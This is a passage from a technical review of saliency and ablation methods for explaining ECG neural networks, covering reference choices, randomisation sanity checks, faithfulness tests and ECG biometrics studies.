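The three maps are all arithmetically correct but give different results. The plain gradient ranks the ST segment highest and the R peak lowest. Gradient times input scores all four equally, because the R peak's large voltage makes up for its small weight. With a normal beat as the reference, the ST segment gets all the attribution.

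In a network this simple, DeepLIFT and Shapley values agree with integrated gradients whenever they share a reference. They can differ once the network has a pooling step that keeps the larger of two values. Suppose the score is the larger of the R voltage (1.5) and the T voltage (0.3), and the reference is zero. Along the straight line from the reference, R is always larger, so integrated gradients gives R 1.5 and T nothing. The Shapley value averages each voltage's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. If T comes first, it raises the score by 0.3, and R then adds 1.2. If R comes first, it adds 1.5 and T adds nothing. The averages are 1.35 for R and 0.15 for T.

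Gradient times input also depends on where zero is set on the voltage scale. If we add 1 mV to every sample in the four-sample heartbeat and subtract 6.2 from the network's output to compensate, the final output is unchanged for every heartbeat. But gradient times input becomes 2.3, 0.5, 3.3 and 1.3, and the R peak drops from joint first to last.

### Why the QRS complex scores high anyway

The R peak is the tallest part of most beats, so any formula that multiplies by voltage favours it. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for 13 methods. They trained four networks, each to detect one heart condition, and calculated the rank correlation between the size of the voltage and the size of the score. The correlation averaged 0.69 for integrated gradients and 0.57 for gradient times input, compared with 0.07 for the plain gradient and 0.02 for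 SmoothGrad.

Some of that correlation exists by construction, as they acknowledge, and a network could also have good reasons to rely on tall waves. Their result for ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply to the heart muscle, is harder to explain in these ways. Under clinical guidelines, doctors look for ischaemia in the ST segment, where a random map would put 38.1% of its weight. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards and divides it among the inputs at each layer. One version of this method put 4.6% of the weight on the ST segment. When they replaced the input voltage in the formula with only the voltage's sign, the share rose to 63.8%. The network and the recordings were the same, so the difference comes from the formula. This doesn't prove that the network used the ST segment, since they compared the maps with guidelines and did not test faithfulness. They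 also invented the sign-based version, which they disclose.

A flat reference has much the same effect as multiplying by voltage, because the R peak is farthest from it. Flat references are still common. *CardioLoom* (2026), an ECG foundation model, uses an all-zero ECG as its reference. Getnet and colleagues object that no state of the heart produces such a signal.

Methods without any multiplication can still favour sharp edges. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and added a watermark to some of the photos. When the watermark was much more common on dogs in the training data, the networks used it, and their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test photos where it no longer helped. But all five saliency methods highlighted the watermark about equally whether or not it had been useful in training. Its presence explained more than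 45% of the variation in the weight the maps gave that area, while its usefulness explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge filter.

These were photos, but the steep sides of the QRS complex in an ECG are an obvious counterpart to the watermark's edges. Pooling is one reason to expect a similar effect. When a layer keeps only the largest value in a group, the gradient flows back only to the samples that produced that value. Even untrained filters typically respond several times more strongly at the R peak than at the T wave, so those samples will often belong to the QRS complex.

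When windows are cut around the R peak, a saliency map that highlights fixed sample positions can appear to highlight waves, as with the classifier that reads one sample. The edges of the window add a smaller bias because fewer filter positions cover the samples near them. A 15-sample filter covers the first sample in at most 8 positions and a sample in the middle in 15. In EDITH's window, the visible part of the P wave occupies the first 30 samples, so this bias works slightly against it.

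Averaging saliency maps over beats aligned at the R peak hides waves whose position varies from beat to beat. Suppose every beat's map has one-sample spikes of height 1 at the R peak and at the top of the P wave, and the P wave's position varies evenly over 20 samples. The average map has height 1 at the R peak but only 0.05 across the P region. The two waves have the same total weight, but the P wave almost disappears on a colour scale.

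### How much weight is a lot?

If a saliency map puts 60% of its weight on the QRS complex, which fills 50 of the window's 256 samples (19.5%), the map seems to favour the QRS complex threefold. But this share of time, the duration baseline, is much too low a baseline for a formula that multiplies by voltage, because voltages are usually largest in the QRS complex.

Suppose the QRS complex also holds 70% of the summed absolute amplitude, and the network has the same weight $w$ at every sample. Under gradient times input, the share on the QRS complex is

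$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{QRS}} |w\,x_i|}{\sum_{i} |w\,x_i|} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{QRS}} |x_i|}{\sum_{i} |x_i|} = 70\%$$

The weight cancels out. This network only adds up voltages and has nothing specific to the QRS complex, yet its map scores higher than the map with 60%.

Gumpfer and colleagues rescale these shares by subtracting the baseline and dividing by 100 minus the baseline, so that chance becomes 0% and a perfect score stays at 100%. The map with a 60% share then scores +50% against the duration baseline and −33% against the amplitude baseline.

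A share of 70% is realistic. If we draw each wave as a triangle of typical size, the QRS complex accounts for about 73% of the amplitude in a window like EDITH's. But EDITH subtracts the window's average voltage, which makes the flat stretches non-zero and lowers the share to about 49%. The amplitude baseline therefore has to be calculated from the exact numbers the network receives.

Gumpfer and colleagues report both baselines for real recordings. For right bundle branch block, a conduction delay that widens the QRS complex, a random map put 31.9% of its weight on the complex. The positive part of the ECG itself, used as a saliency map, put 60.7% there. The plain gradient put 68.1% there, only a little more than the ECG baseline. Integrated gradients put 96.2% there, well above both baselines, so neither the duration nor the amplitude of the complex alone explains that result.

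They did not test a position baseline, which matters most for beat-aligned windows like EDITH's. A simple baseline is the average map of everyone else in the dataset. If a person's map is no closer to that person's own waves than this average is, the map gives no evidence that the network follows those waves.

A study of children's breathing shows why such comparisons are worth reporting. In *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds*, Akbasli and Serin (2026) trained networks on recordings in which physicians had marked where each sound started and ended. The AUROC for separating normal sounds from abnormal ones, such as crackles and wheezes, was 0.95. Occlusion maps for this task put 80% of their weight inside the marked sound, but that sound took up 70% of the clip, so a map with evenly spread weight would have scored 70%. For a second task, naming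 the type of sound, the maps put 67% of their weight inside the marked sound, which took up 63% of the clip. Akbasli and Serin concluded that the maps do not locate the abnormal sound, even though the network recognises it very well.

### A region is not a measurement

Even a map that passes all these checks shows only which part of the signal mattered. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of twelve methods, notes that a highlighted T wave could reflect the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval.

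A T wave that comes later, grows taller or becomes broader can change the voltage at a single sample by the same amount. Suppose the T wave is a triangle that peaks at 0.3 mV, 280 ms after the R peak, and ends at 360 ms. A network that reads only the voltage at 340 ms gets 0.075 mV. It gets 0.15 mV if the whole wave comes 20 ms later, if the wave is twice as tall, or if the wave peaks at the usual time but ends at 400 ms. The network's output is the same in all three cases, and so is the saliency map, which has one spike on the falling side of the T wave. The map shows which sample the network reads, but a cardiologist would describe the three changes as a longer QT interval, a taller T wave and a broader T wave.

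A saliency map represents intervals even worse, because it scores single samples and an interval is the time between two landmarks. A network that measures the time between two R peaks and one that measures their height can both highlight the R peaks. The end of the PR interval is normally flat, so gradient times input gives it almost no weight. In Gumpfer and colleagues' network for atrioventricular block, in which slow conduction lengthens the PR interval, integrated gradients put 28.1% of its weight on the interval, less than the 34.0% for a random map. The plain gradient put 64.0% there, which matches the guidelines better. But no single sample contains the interval's length, so the map cannot show whether the network measured it.

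*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) shows the same problem for rhythm, using a network built by hand. The network tells slow waves, at about one cycle per second, from fast ones, at about four, by passing the signal through a filter for each and averaging each filter's output. Integrated gradients highlights points at regular intervals along the signal, which gives little idea of what the network does. The paper then rewrites the signal as a sum of pure frequencies and applies the method to those components. For slow waves, the method assigns all the importance to the one-cycle component, and for fast waves, to the four-cycle component.

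This method should work well for heart rate, and Kechris and colleagues apply it to a network that estimates heart rate from a wearable device. It would probably help less with the PR interval, which is a delay between two waves and has no frequency of its own.

### Lining up the reference

Getnet and colleagues deal with timing by changing the reference. Their network took wireless ECGs from 54 people and recognised which of seven activities, from sitting to running, each person was doing, with 98.5% accuracy. As a reference they used an ECG recorded while sitting. A recording can start anywhere in the heartbeat, so they first slide the reference along to match the target. If $t$ is the target signal, $b$ the resting one and $P$ the number of samples in a resting heartbeat, they choose the shift

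$$s = \underset{p \in \{0,\dots,P-1\}}{\arg\max}\ \left|\sum_k t_k\, b_{(k+p) \bmod P}\right|$$

For each possible shift, the method multiplies the two signals sample by sample and adds up the products. At typical heights, two coinciding R peaks contribute 25 times as much to the sum as two coinciding T-wave peaks, so the method in effect lines up the R peaks. This removes differences that come only from where the recording started.

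With this reference, the QRS complex scored low for nearly every activity, and the parts of the beat labelled as the T and P waves scored highest. Getnet and colleagues attribute this to exercise changing the QRS complex least, which is plausible. But the result also comes partly from the method. Integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the signal's difference from the reference, and that difference is small wherever two similar QRS complexes overlap.

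The shift does not correct for heart rate either. If a person's QT interval is 400 ms at 60 beats per minute, the usual square-root rule predicts 283 ms at 120. The T wave then ends 117 ms earlier than in the reference, and the method records this change in timing as a large difference in voltage. Later beats move completely out of alignment with the reference.

The labels can also be wrong. Getnet and colleagues divide the time from one R peak to the next into four equal parts, which they match approximately to the ST segment, the T wave, the P wave and the stretch between the P wave and the QRS complex. A typical P wave starts about 180 ms before the R peak. At heart rates below about 83 beats per minute, the fourth part is longer than that, so it contains the whole P wave and the third part, labelled "P wave", contains none of it. For gentle activities such as standing, a high score in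 the third part may therefore be unrelated to the P wave.

### Samples that only cancel noise

A network can also have good reason to use a sample that carries no information about the diagnosis. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Suppose a diagnosis depends only on the height of the T wave, $h$, but breathing and movement shift the whole signal up or down by an amount $d$. The sample at the top of the T wave then reads $h + d$, and a sample from the flat stretch before the P wave reads $d$. A sensible network subtracts one from the other:

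$$S = (h + d) - d = h$$

The plain gradient is 1 at the T wave and −1 in the flat stretch, so a map of absolute values shows them as equally important. With $h = 0.3$ and $d = 0.5$, gradient times input gives 0.8 at the T wave and −0.5 in the flat stretch. Both methods give the flat stretch a large value, although it would be useless for diagnosis on its own. Cardiologists do the same subtraction when they measure a wave's height from the baseline.

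Wilming and colleagues analyzed many explanation methods on two inputs of this kind. They found that the plain gradient, integrated gradients and the usual form of Shapley values all give weight to the suppressor, and that this weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. Keeping only the top-ranked inputs therefore doesn't solve the problem.

The QRS complex could play this part too. Suppose every patient's R wave is really 1.5 mV high and only the T waves differ, but poor electrode contact shrinks some recordings. A network can cancel the shrinkage by dividing the T-wave voltage by the R-wave voltage. For a T wave of 0.3 mV, gradient times input gives 0.2 to the T wave and −0.2 to the R wave. The map correctly shows that the network uses the R wave, but the network uses it only to correct the recording's scale.

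Some methods that take account of the data do assign zero to a suppressor. One that Wilming and colleagues examine replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the network's output, which measures how much the two vary together across patients. In the example with drift, the output is $h$ and the signal in the flat stretch is $d$. These are unrelated, so their covariance is zero, and only the T wave gets a nonzero value.

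## Whether saliency maps depend on what the network learned

Every formula in the previous section also produces a map for an untrained network, because random weights still give a gradient. If that map looks like the trained network's, neither map is evidence that training taught the network anything about waves. Researchers check for this by scrambling a trained network's weights and computing the map again. They also train new copies from different random seeds to see whether the maps agree, and train networks on tasks where they already know the relevant wave.

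### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two randomisation tests for image networks. In the weight test, they computed a trained network's saliency map for an image, then replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers and computed the map again. They continued down the network, randomising one more layer each time until no trained weights were left, and compared each new map with the original. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, also describes a version that shuffles the trained weights within a layer, which changes only their arrangement.

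In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. It could do this only by memorising the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. A map that depends on the link between images and labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels. The equivalent for EDITH would be to shuffle the names across heartbeats, so that the waves are unrelated to the names, then train a new network and see whether its maps still highlight Q, R and S.

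The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every layer on the way back, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no network.

Adebayo and colleagues traced this partly to the convolutional design. They took a network with one random filter, which keeps the positive outputs and adds them up, and showed that its gradient map mostly captures edges. The same thing happens on an ECG. Suppose the filter has only two weights, −1 and 1:

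$$S(x) = \sum_t \max(0,\; x_{t+1} - x_t)$$

This score is the total amount by which the signal rises. The rise from a low point to the next high point depends only on the voltages at those two points, because the voltages in between cancel out. On a smooth, noise-free heartbeat, the gradient is therefore +1 at the top of the P, R and T waves and −1 at the bottom of the Q and S waves. It is also nonzero at some of the points where a wave meets the flat baseline, and zero everywhere else.

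This map looks like the work of an expert who has marked the fiducial points by hand, but nobody trained the network, and it knows nothing about people or diseases. Changing the weights to 1 and −1 gives a map that marks the same tops and bottoms. A randomisation test would therefore expose the problem immediately. (On a real recording, every small wiggle of noise would add marks of its own.)

If the map for an input stays the same when the weights are random, it fails the test and cannot show what the network learned. Passing is much weaker evidence, because even a map of random numbers, drawn afresh each time, would pass perfectly. At most, a pass shows that the weights affect the map in some way.

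The result can also depend on how one measures the similarity between maps. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores instead of their sizes. For integrated gradients and gradient times input on a large photo network, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs of the scores, the correlation stayed well above zero, and the outline of the bird in their example photo was still visible. Both formulas multiply by the input, which doesn't change when the weights do. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the weight test on a newer kind of image network and found more similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation.

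### Ninety ECG networks and twelve methods

In March 2026, Arends and colleagues published a much larger set of tests on ECGs, using 873,710 recordings from 192,257 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. Each recording was a median beat, which the ECG machine's software makes by aligning all the beats in ten seconds and combining them into one typical beat with less noise. The team trained 90 networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses, and the ten networks for a diagnosis differed only in seed. The diagnoses were sinus rhythm (the normal rhythm), slow and fast forms of sinus rhythm, atrial fibrillation, first-degree atrioventricular block, left and right bundle branch block, low QRS voltage and left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened left ventricle). The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. The team then applied twelve saliency methods to ECGs from 250 patients held out of training.

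Different methods often gave very different maps for the same network and heartbeat. Maps from two closely related variants of integrated gradients correlated at 0.96, but correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low. The methods measure different things, so Arends and colleagues don't treat the disagreement as proof that any of them is wrong. But because the maps differ so much, a researcher who tries several methods has a fair chance of finding one that highlights the expected wave.

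The maps also changed from seed to seed. For most methods, the maps from two copies of a network had an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad was the most consistent at 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, was the least at 0.29. Even for sinus rhythm, where one might expect only a few parts of the beat to matter, the average over all methods was 0.57.

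Agreement may be low because the method is unreliable, or because the copies use different parts of the heartbeat, each of which is good enough for an AUROC above 0.95. A correlation cannot show which explanation is right. In either case, a map from a single copy is weak evidence of what networks in general learn from training on diagnoses.

High agreement between the maps of separately trained copies is not conclusive either. An edge detector would score a perfect 1 because it gives the same map whatever the network is. SmoothGrad also raises agreement, since averaging over noisy copies of the signal removes much of the rapid variation that differs from one network to the next. It would be more useful to measure how much higher the correlation is between two separately trained copies than between a trained copy and an untrained one. If two trained copies agree at 0.82 and a trained and an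 untrained copy agree at 0.75, most of the agreement doesn't come from training.

To save computing time, Arends and colleagues ran the weight test on only one network, which was trained to detect atrial fibrillation. The correlation with the original maps fell for all methods within the first three steps, as fast as the network's AUROC did. It ended near zero for most methods. For the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, it declined more slowly and never quite reached zero.

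The last experiment tested whether the highlighted samples mattered to the network. It ranked the samples by the size of their scores and replaced the top 1%, then another 1%, until 30% had been replaced. Each new value was interpolated from neighbouring samples, with some random noise added. If a map is faithful, replacing the samples it ranks highest should quickly ruin the network's performance.

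| Method | Correlation with original map after full randomisation | AUROC after replacing 30% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | above zero | about 0.50 |
| Plain gradient | above zero | about 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | near zero | about 0.65 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | near zero | about 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | near zero | 0.92 |

DeepLiftSHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several references. Most of the remaining methods ended at about 0.75. The network did no better than chance with the SmoothGrad ranking, but lost very little performance with the Grad-CAM ranking.

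So SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were among the worst methods on one test and among the best on the other, and Grad-CAM's results were the reverse. Arends and colleagues report both results but do not explain why they differ.

### How a map can fail one test and do well on the other

A map that always marked the QRS complex, whatever the network had learned, would fail the weight test completely because it would never change. But it would probably do well when researchers replace the highlighted samples, since doctors define several of the nine diagnoses by the QRS complex. In a median beat, the complex is also in nearly the same place for everyone, so the map could be drawn without using the signal. A map can therefore mark samples that matter without depending on what the network learned.

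An untrained network may also be sensitive to the same parts of the input as a trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised this objection to the original tests in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Adebayo and colleagues had used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a blank background. Both trained and untrained networks should respond to the digit, because the rest of the image is blank. If their maps look alike, the cause may be the task rather than a flaw in the method.

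Yona and Greenfeld tested this by designing tasks where trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they put two small photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and gave a label that depended on only one of them. The untrained network's maps covered both photos, while the trained network's covered only the one that determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. They concluded that the tests may be too weak to show which of two methods is better.

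A median beat resembles an MNIST digit, with one object in a standard position and flat stretches around it. The maps of trained and untrained networks should therefore be somewhat similar, particularly since even random filters typically respond several times more strongly at the R peak than at the T wave. Binder and colleagues made a related argument about image networks in 2023. When a researcher randomises a network from the top down, the lower layers still produce large values in the same places as before, and these tend to keep a large influence on the output whatever the weights above them are.

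Removing the signs of the scores could account for much of the remaining correlation. Suppose a fifth of the samples lie in the QRS complex, and gradients there are typically four times as large as elsewhere in any network, trained or not. Suppose also that the gradients are otherwise random, drawn from a bell curve around zero and independent between networks. The expected correlation between two networks' maps is then zero. If we remove the minus signs, it rises to about 0.39, because both maps are high in the QRS complex and low elsewhere. Captum, the software library that Arends and colleagues used, removes the signs from the plain gradient by default. If they kept this setting, we should expect a correlation above zero for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, even if training determined all the finer detail.

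The way they replaced samples may have favoured the same two methods. Let $g_i$ be the gradient at sample $i$, and suppose we add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every sample in a set $A$. If the noise is small, the variance of the resulting change in the score is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta S) \approx \sigma^2 \sum_{i \in A} g_i^2$$

For a given number of samples, this is largest when $A$ contains the samples with the largest gradients. Ranking samples by the plain gradient is therefore close to the best possible way to find those where noise does damage. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, suits the test even better if the noise is large. These advantages have little to do with whether the network uses the height of a wave.

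The article describes the noise in two ways. According to the text, the researchers added a small amount of noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, but according to a figure caption, they multiplied the interpolated values by noise. If the noise grows with the voltage, the best ranking by the same reasoning is gradient times input, which also did well. If the noise is the same size everywhere and the unit is millivolts, it is larger than a typical P wave. The heartbeats would then be unlike any in the network's training data, and its AUROC could fall for that reason alone. One remedy, covered in the next section, is to retrain the network after the change.

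Grad-CAM's coarse maps may also partly explain its poor result. Neighbouring samples get nearly the same score, so the top 30% form long unbroken stretches, while the plain gradient's top samples are scattered over the whole beat. Noise in one stretch may leave the other waves readable.

Two further comparisons would help to settle this. One is to replace the same number of samples at random, for which the article gives no AUROC. The other is to replace samples in the trained network's input using the ranking from an untrained network's map. If performance falls as fast as it does with the trained network's map, that map's success doesn't depend on training. If it falls much more slowly, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do carry information about what the network learned, despite the correlation that remains after randomisation.

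### Tasks with a known answer

A network trained to measure the height of the T wave should depend on the T wave, so a good saliency map should highlight it. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* (Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to measure seven quantities, including the PR interval and the heights of the R and T waves. The study used ECGs from 8,939 people to train the networks and from 6,667 others to test them. On median beats, the T-wave network had an average error of 5.8 microvolts, compared with 129 for always guessing the average height.

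Their maps, from a version of Grad-CAM, usually highlighted the expected wave. They also checked that the networks relied on that wave by blanking out parts of the ECG. The average error in T-wave height rose to 339 microvolts when they blanked out the T wave, but only to 8.7 microvolts when they blanked out the QRS complex. This is much stronger evidence of which wave the maps should highlight than an assumption about what the network ought to use.

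For the PR interval, the map also highlighted the T wave, even though the interval ends before the T wave begins. Hicks and colleagues suggest that the network needs to process the whole heartbeat before it can narrow its search. But blanking the T wave raised the error only from 2.7 to 3.8 ms, while blanking the P wave raised it to 33 ms. The network depended on the T wave only slightly, and a reader of the map could easily have overestimated that dependence.

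Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, did a similar experiment with nine saliency methods. They had medical experts judge the maps and measured the effect of perturbing the highlighted samples. The best method depended on which interval or height the network was measuring, and the experts and the perturbation test often disagreed. Storås and colleagues recommend using several methods. This is sensible if the researcher chooses between them on a known task, but it makes the problem worse if the researcher chooses afterwards, by which map looks most like what a cardiologist would expect.

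*Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2023) reports the most worrying result for claims about the QRS complex. It used separate networks to predict the heights of the P, R and T waves, and three of the four saliency methods favoured the R peak whichever wave the network had to measure. The paper's text and one of its captions are inconsistent about whether the plain gradient passed this test. The other methods highlighted the R peak even when the network had to measure the P wave, so the same highlight in a network that identifies people is very weak evidence that the network relies on the QRS complex.

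Other tests use diagnoses for which someone has marked the relevant part of the signal. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022), by Suh and colleagues, compared eleven methods on networks that detect abnormal heart rhythms. The localisation score measures how well the map matches the marked region, and the pointing game counts how often the map's highest point falls inside it. A third measure is how fast the network's output degrades as the researchers remove samples. Grad-CAM did far better than the other methods, but in the experiment by Arends and colleagues it was the worst at finding samples that mattered.

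These results can be reconciled because the tasks require different levels of detail. If the marked region is as long as a whole heartbeat, a coarse map can find it easily. In a single median beat, the map has to pick out the right samples within the beat. A method that finds the abnormal beat in a long recording may therefore be no good for telling a P wave from a QRS complex. Arends and colleagues cite a later study by Suh's group, from 2024, as one reason for saying that there is no agreed way to choose a method for a given task.

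Known-answer tests are also limited, because researchers may not fully know the answer. The network of Hicks and colleagues estimated heart rate from a median beat with an average error of 1.6 beats per minute, compared with 8.6 for guessing the average, even though heart rate is normally calculated from the RR interval and a median beat contains only one R peak. Blanking any one of the three waves increased the error, and blanking the T wave increased it most. That would make sense if the network partly used the QT interval, which shortens as the heart speeds up, though the experiment doesn't prove this. A researcher who expected every map to highlight the RR interval would have wrongly marked down those that didn't.

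If a saliency method passes the test on a network that measures T waves, we know it can find a T wave when the network relies on one. We still need to check that it works on a network that recognises people, because the signal, the architecture and the number of relevant waves may all be different.

### When the prediction is wrong

Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) found evidence that the measured faithfulness of a map can depend on whether the network got the answer right. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, they trained two networks on pictures of single heartbeats to detect dangerous lengthening of the QT interval. One network received ordinary black traces, and the other received traces with the area under the QT interval coloured according to a risk chart that doctors use. When they tested both networks on people with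 epilepsy, the AUROC at the first visit was 0.903 with colour and 0.719 without.

To measure faithfulness, they perturbed the parts of the picture that a map highlighted and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. The colour network scored higher with all eight saliency methods, but its scores depended heavily on whether it had detected the beat. With guided backpropagation, its median faithfulness was 0.698 for at-risk beats that it flagged correctly and −0.092 for those it missed. The rank correlation between faithfulness and predicted risk ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 across methods.

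This is probably because a low score can't fall far. If a network gives a heartbeat a risk of 0.9, destroying the right region can lower the risk by almost 0.9. If it gives a risk of 0.05, destroying any region can lower the risk by at most 0.05. The map for a missed beat may still correctly show what little the network responded to.

Hutchinson and colleagues then looked only at the 20 at-risk beats that both networks had classified correctly. The colour network no longer scored higher on faithfulness, and for three methods the black-trace network scored higher. Without this check, the colours might have seemed to make the explanations more faithful, when they had mainly made the network better at detecting risk. Both networks process pictures and were first trained on ordinary photos, so the exact numbers may not carry over to networks that process voltages. But the problem with low scores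 applies to any test that measures faithfulness by how far an output falls.

### What a pass supports in practice

Some ECG researchers now run these tests. *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals*, published in September 2026, put three kinds of saliency map through standard sanity checks and also had a cardiologist review them. Two of the three were guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the methods that failed in 2018. That failure makes it important to run the checks on the actual network and data, but given Yona and Greenfeld's results, it isn't a reason to reject the methods in advance.

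*Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, from June 2026, reports maps with 61.4% of their saliency on the QRS complex, 19.7% on the P wave and 14.2% on the T wave. Removing the 20% of samples that the maps ranked highest lowered the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% when a random map ranked the samples. Randomising the network's weights also changed the maps substantially.

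This is good evidence that the maps depend on the weights and find samples that matter more than random ones. It is much weaker evidence that the network relied particularly on the QRS complex, because a random map is a weak baseline. A map that picks the samples with the largest voltages would be a stronger one, and the 61.4% means little without that comparison. The paper also averaged these shares only over recordings that the network had classified correctly, and Hutchinson and colleagues' results suggest that maps will look most faithful on such recordings.

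Changing what a network learned may be more informative than destroying what it learned. *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations*, also from June 2026, pretrained some networks on labels for heart rhythm and others on labels for the shape of the waves. It then computed maps by deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output score back through the layers. In the examples shown, the maps highlighted the QRS complex for networks trained on rhythm and the P wave for those trained on shape. The examples come from two datasets, so differences between the heartbeats could explain part of this result.

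A second comparison avoids that problem. The researchers took networks already trained on rhythm labels and retrained them to detect atrial fibrillation, using the same dataset each time but varying how many of the earlier layers they froze (kept at fixed weights). With few or no frozen layers, one type of network produced maps that partly emphasised the P wave and the stretch between the T wave and the next QRS complex. With more frozen layers, the emphasis moved to the R peaks. The maps for a second type of network were more mixed. For the first type, the map clearly depended on what the network had learned, but much of that learning came from the earlier rhythm labels. Someone who saw only the final map might have concluded that the network had learned to use the R peak from its training on atrial fibrillation.

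## Removing, moving and isolating waves

Ablation, unlike saliency mapping, alters the recording. A researcher removes or replaces part of it and measures how much the network's output changes. So far, researchers have mostly used ablation to evaluate saliency maps, but it can also test directly whether a network relies on a wave. The result depends on what replaces the wave and whether the network is retrained afterwards.

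### Necessary, sufficient, both or neither

A wave is necessary for a network if the output fails when the wave is removed, and sufficient if the output stays the same when only that wave is left. A wave can be both or neither.

Suppose the QRS complex and the T wave each give a network a score of 1 for the right person, and removing a wave drops its score to 0. If the network keeps the larger of the two scores, either wave is sufficient and neither is necessary. Removing one wave at a time then changes nothing, and a researcher may conclude that the network uses neither. If the network keeps the smaller score, both waves are necessary and neither is sufficient. Researchers can tell these cases apart by removing waves together as well as one at a time, and three waves give only eight combinations to try.

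Mishra, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, found this kind of redundancy among the 12 ECG leads used by a network that detects atrial fibrillation. Blanking any one lead lowered the AUROC by at most 0.0019, so no single lead was necessary. Yet lead II alone gave an AUROC of 0.968, compared with 0.978 for all 12, so it was nearly sufficient. Some of this redundancy is built in, because an ECG machine calculates four of the six limb leads from the other two.

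### What this network uses, and what the data hold

Occlusion slides a window along the recording, replaces the samples inside it with zeros or some other filler, and scores them by the change in output. A deletion curve plots the results of removing samples in order, starting with those that a saliency map ranks highest, as in the test that Arends and colleagues ran. An insertion curve starts from an empty signal and adds the highest-ranked samples first, which tests whether those samples are enough to restore the output. In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, putting back the top 30% of features restored 91.3% of the network's original confidence.

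All three methods test a fixed network on signals that may be unlike anything in its training data. ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues developed for image networks, addresses this by removing the top-ranked samples from the training signals as well as the test signals, then training a new network. Because the new network was trained on signals with gaps, poor performance suggests that the removal probably took out useful information.

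Retraining produces a different network. Suppose the original one recognises people by the QRS complex and ignores the T wave, which would have worked equally well. If we remove every QRS complex and retrain, the new network learns the T wave and accuracy stays the same. This shows that the data still hold the person's identity, but not that the original network could do without the QRS complex. Retraining therefore tests what information the data hold. To test what a particular network uses, we can use occlusion or deletion curves.

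The gaps can also reveal the information the researcher meant to remove. If software blanks each QRS complex from its measured start to its measured end, a retrained network can get the QRS duration from the width of the gaps and the heart rate from their spacing. It could then diagnose bundle branch block, which widens the complex, from data with no QRS complexes. ROAD (remove and debias), the successor to ROAR, makes the gaps harder to detect by filling them with noisy values interpolated from neighbouring samples. It also skips the retraining, so it tests the original network rather than a new one. Arends and colleagues filled their gaps in much the same way.

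### From two people to 1,019

*Explaining ECG Biometrics* (Pinto and Cardoso, 2020) used occlusion and three other methods to find out whether identification depends only on the QRS complex. The network received five-second segments of ECG, cut without detecting any landmarks. Some segments came from PTB, which has hospital recordings of 290 people at rest. The others came from UofTDB, which has noisier single-lead recordings of 1,019 people, made with a few dry electrodes in up to five postures. All signals were sampled at 200 Hz.

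Pinto and Cardoso trained separate networks on groups that grew from 2 people to the whole database, using half of each person's pieces for training and half for testing. Each group contained all the smaller ones. The identification rate for 2 people was 100% on both PTB and UofTDB. On PTB, it fell to 99.5% for 20 people and 97.7% for all 290. On UofTDB, it fell to 95.5% for 20 and 89.7% for 200, then rose slightly to 91.2% for 500 and 91.5% for 1,019. These rates are probably higher than they would be in practice. Pinto and Cardoso deliberately avoided the most realistic test settings because they wanted networks that worked well enough to be worth explaining.

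The other three methods were the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by taking gradients at random points between a reference and a noisy copy of the input. In the small PTB groups, the maps concentrated on the QRS complex, and other parts of the heartbeat gained weight as the groups grew. On UofTDB the weight was more evenly spread, although for one of the two people the QRS complex had the most weight even in a group of 1,019 people.

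It makes sense that larger groups need more of the heartbeat, since telling two people apart takes one yes-or-no distinction, while picking one person out of 1,019 takes at least ten. But the evidence consists of coloured traces, mostly for two people, with no percentages for each wave. The paper also shows only one network per group size. Networks that differ only in their random seed can produce quite different maps, so some of the change between group sizes may be chance. Pinto and Cardoso call for a more objective analysis.

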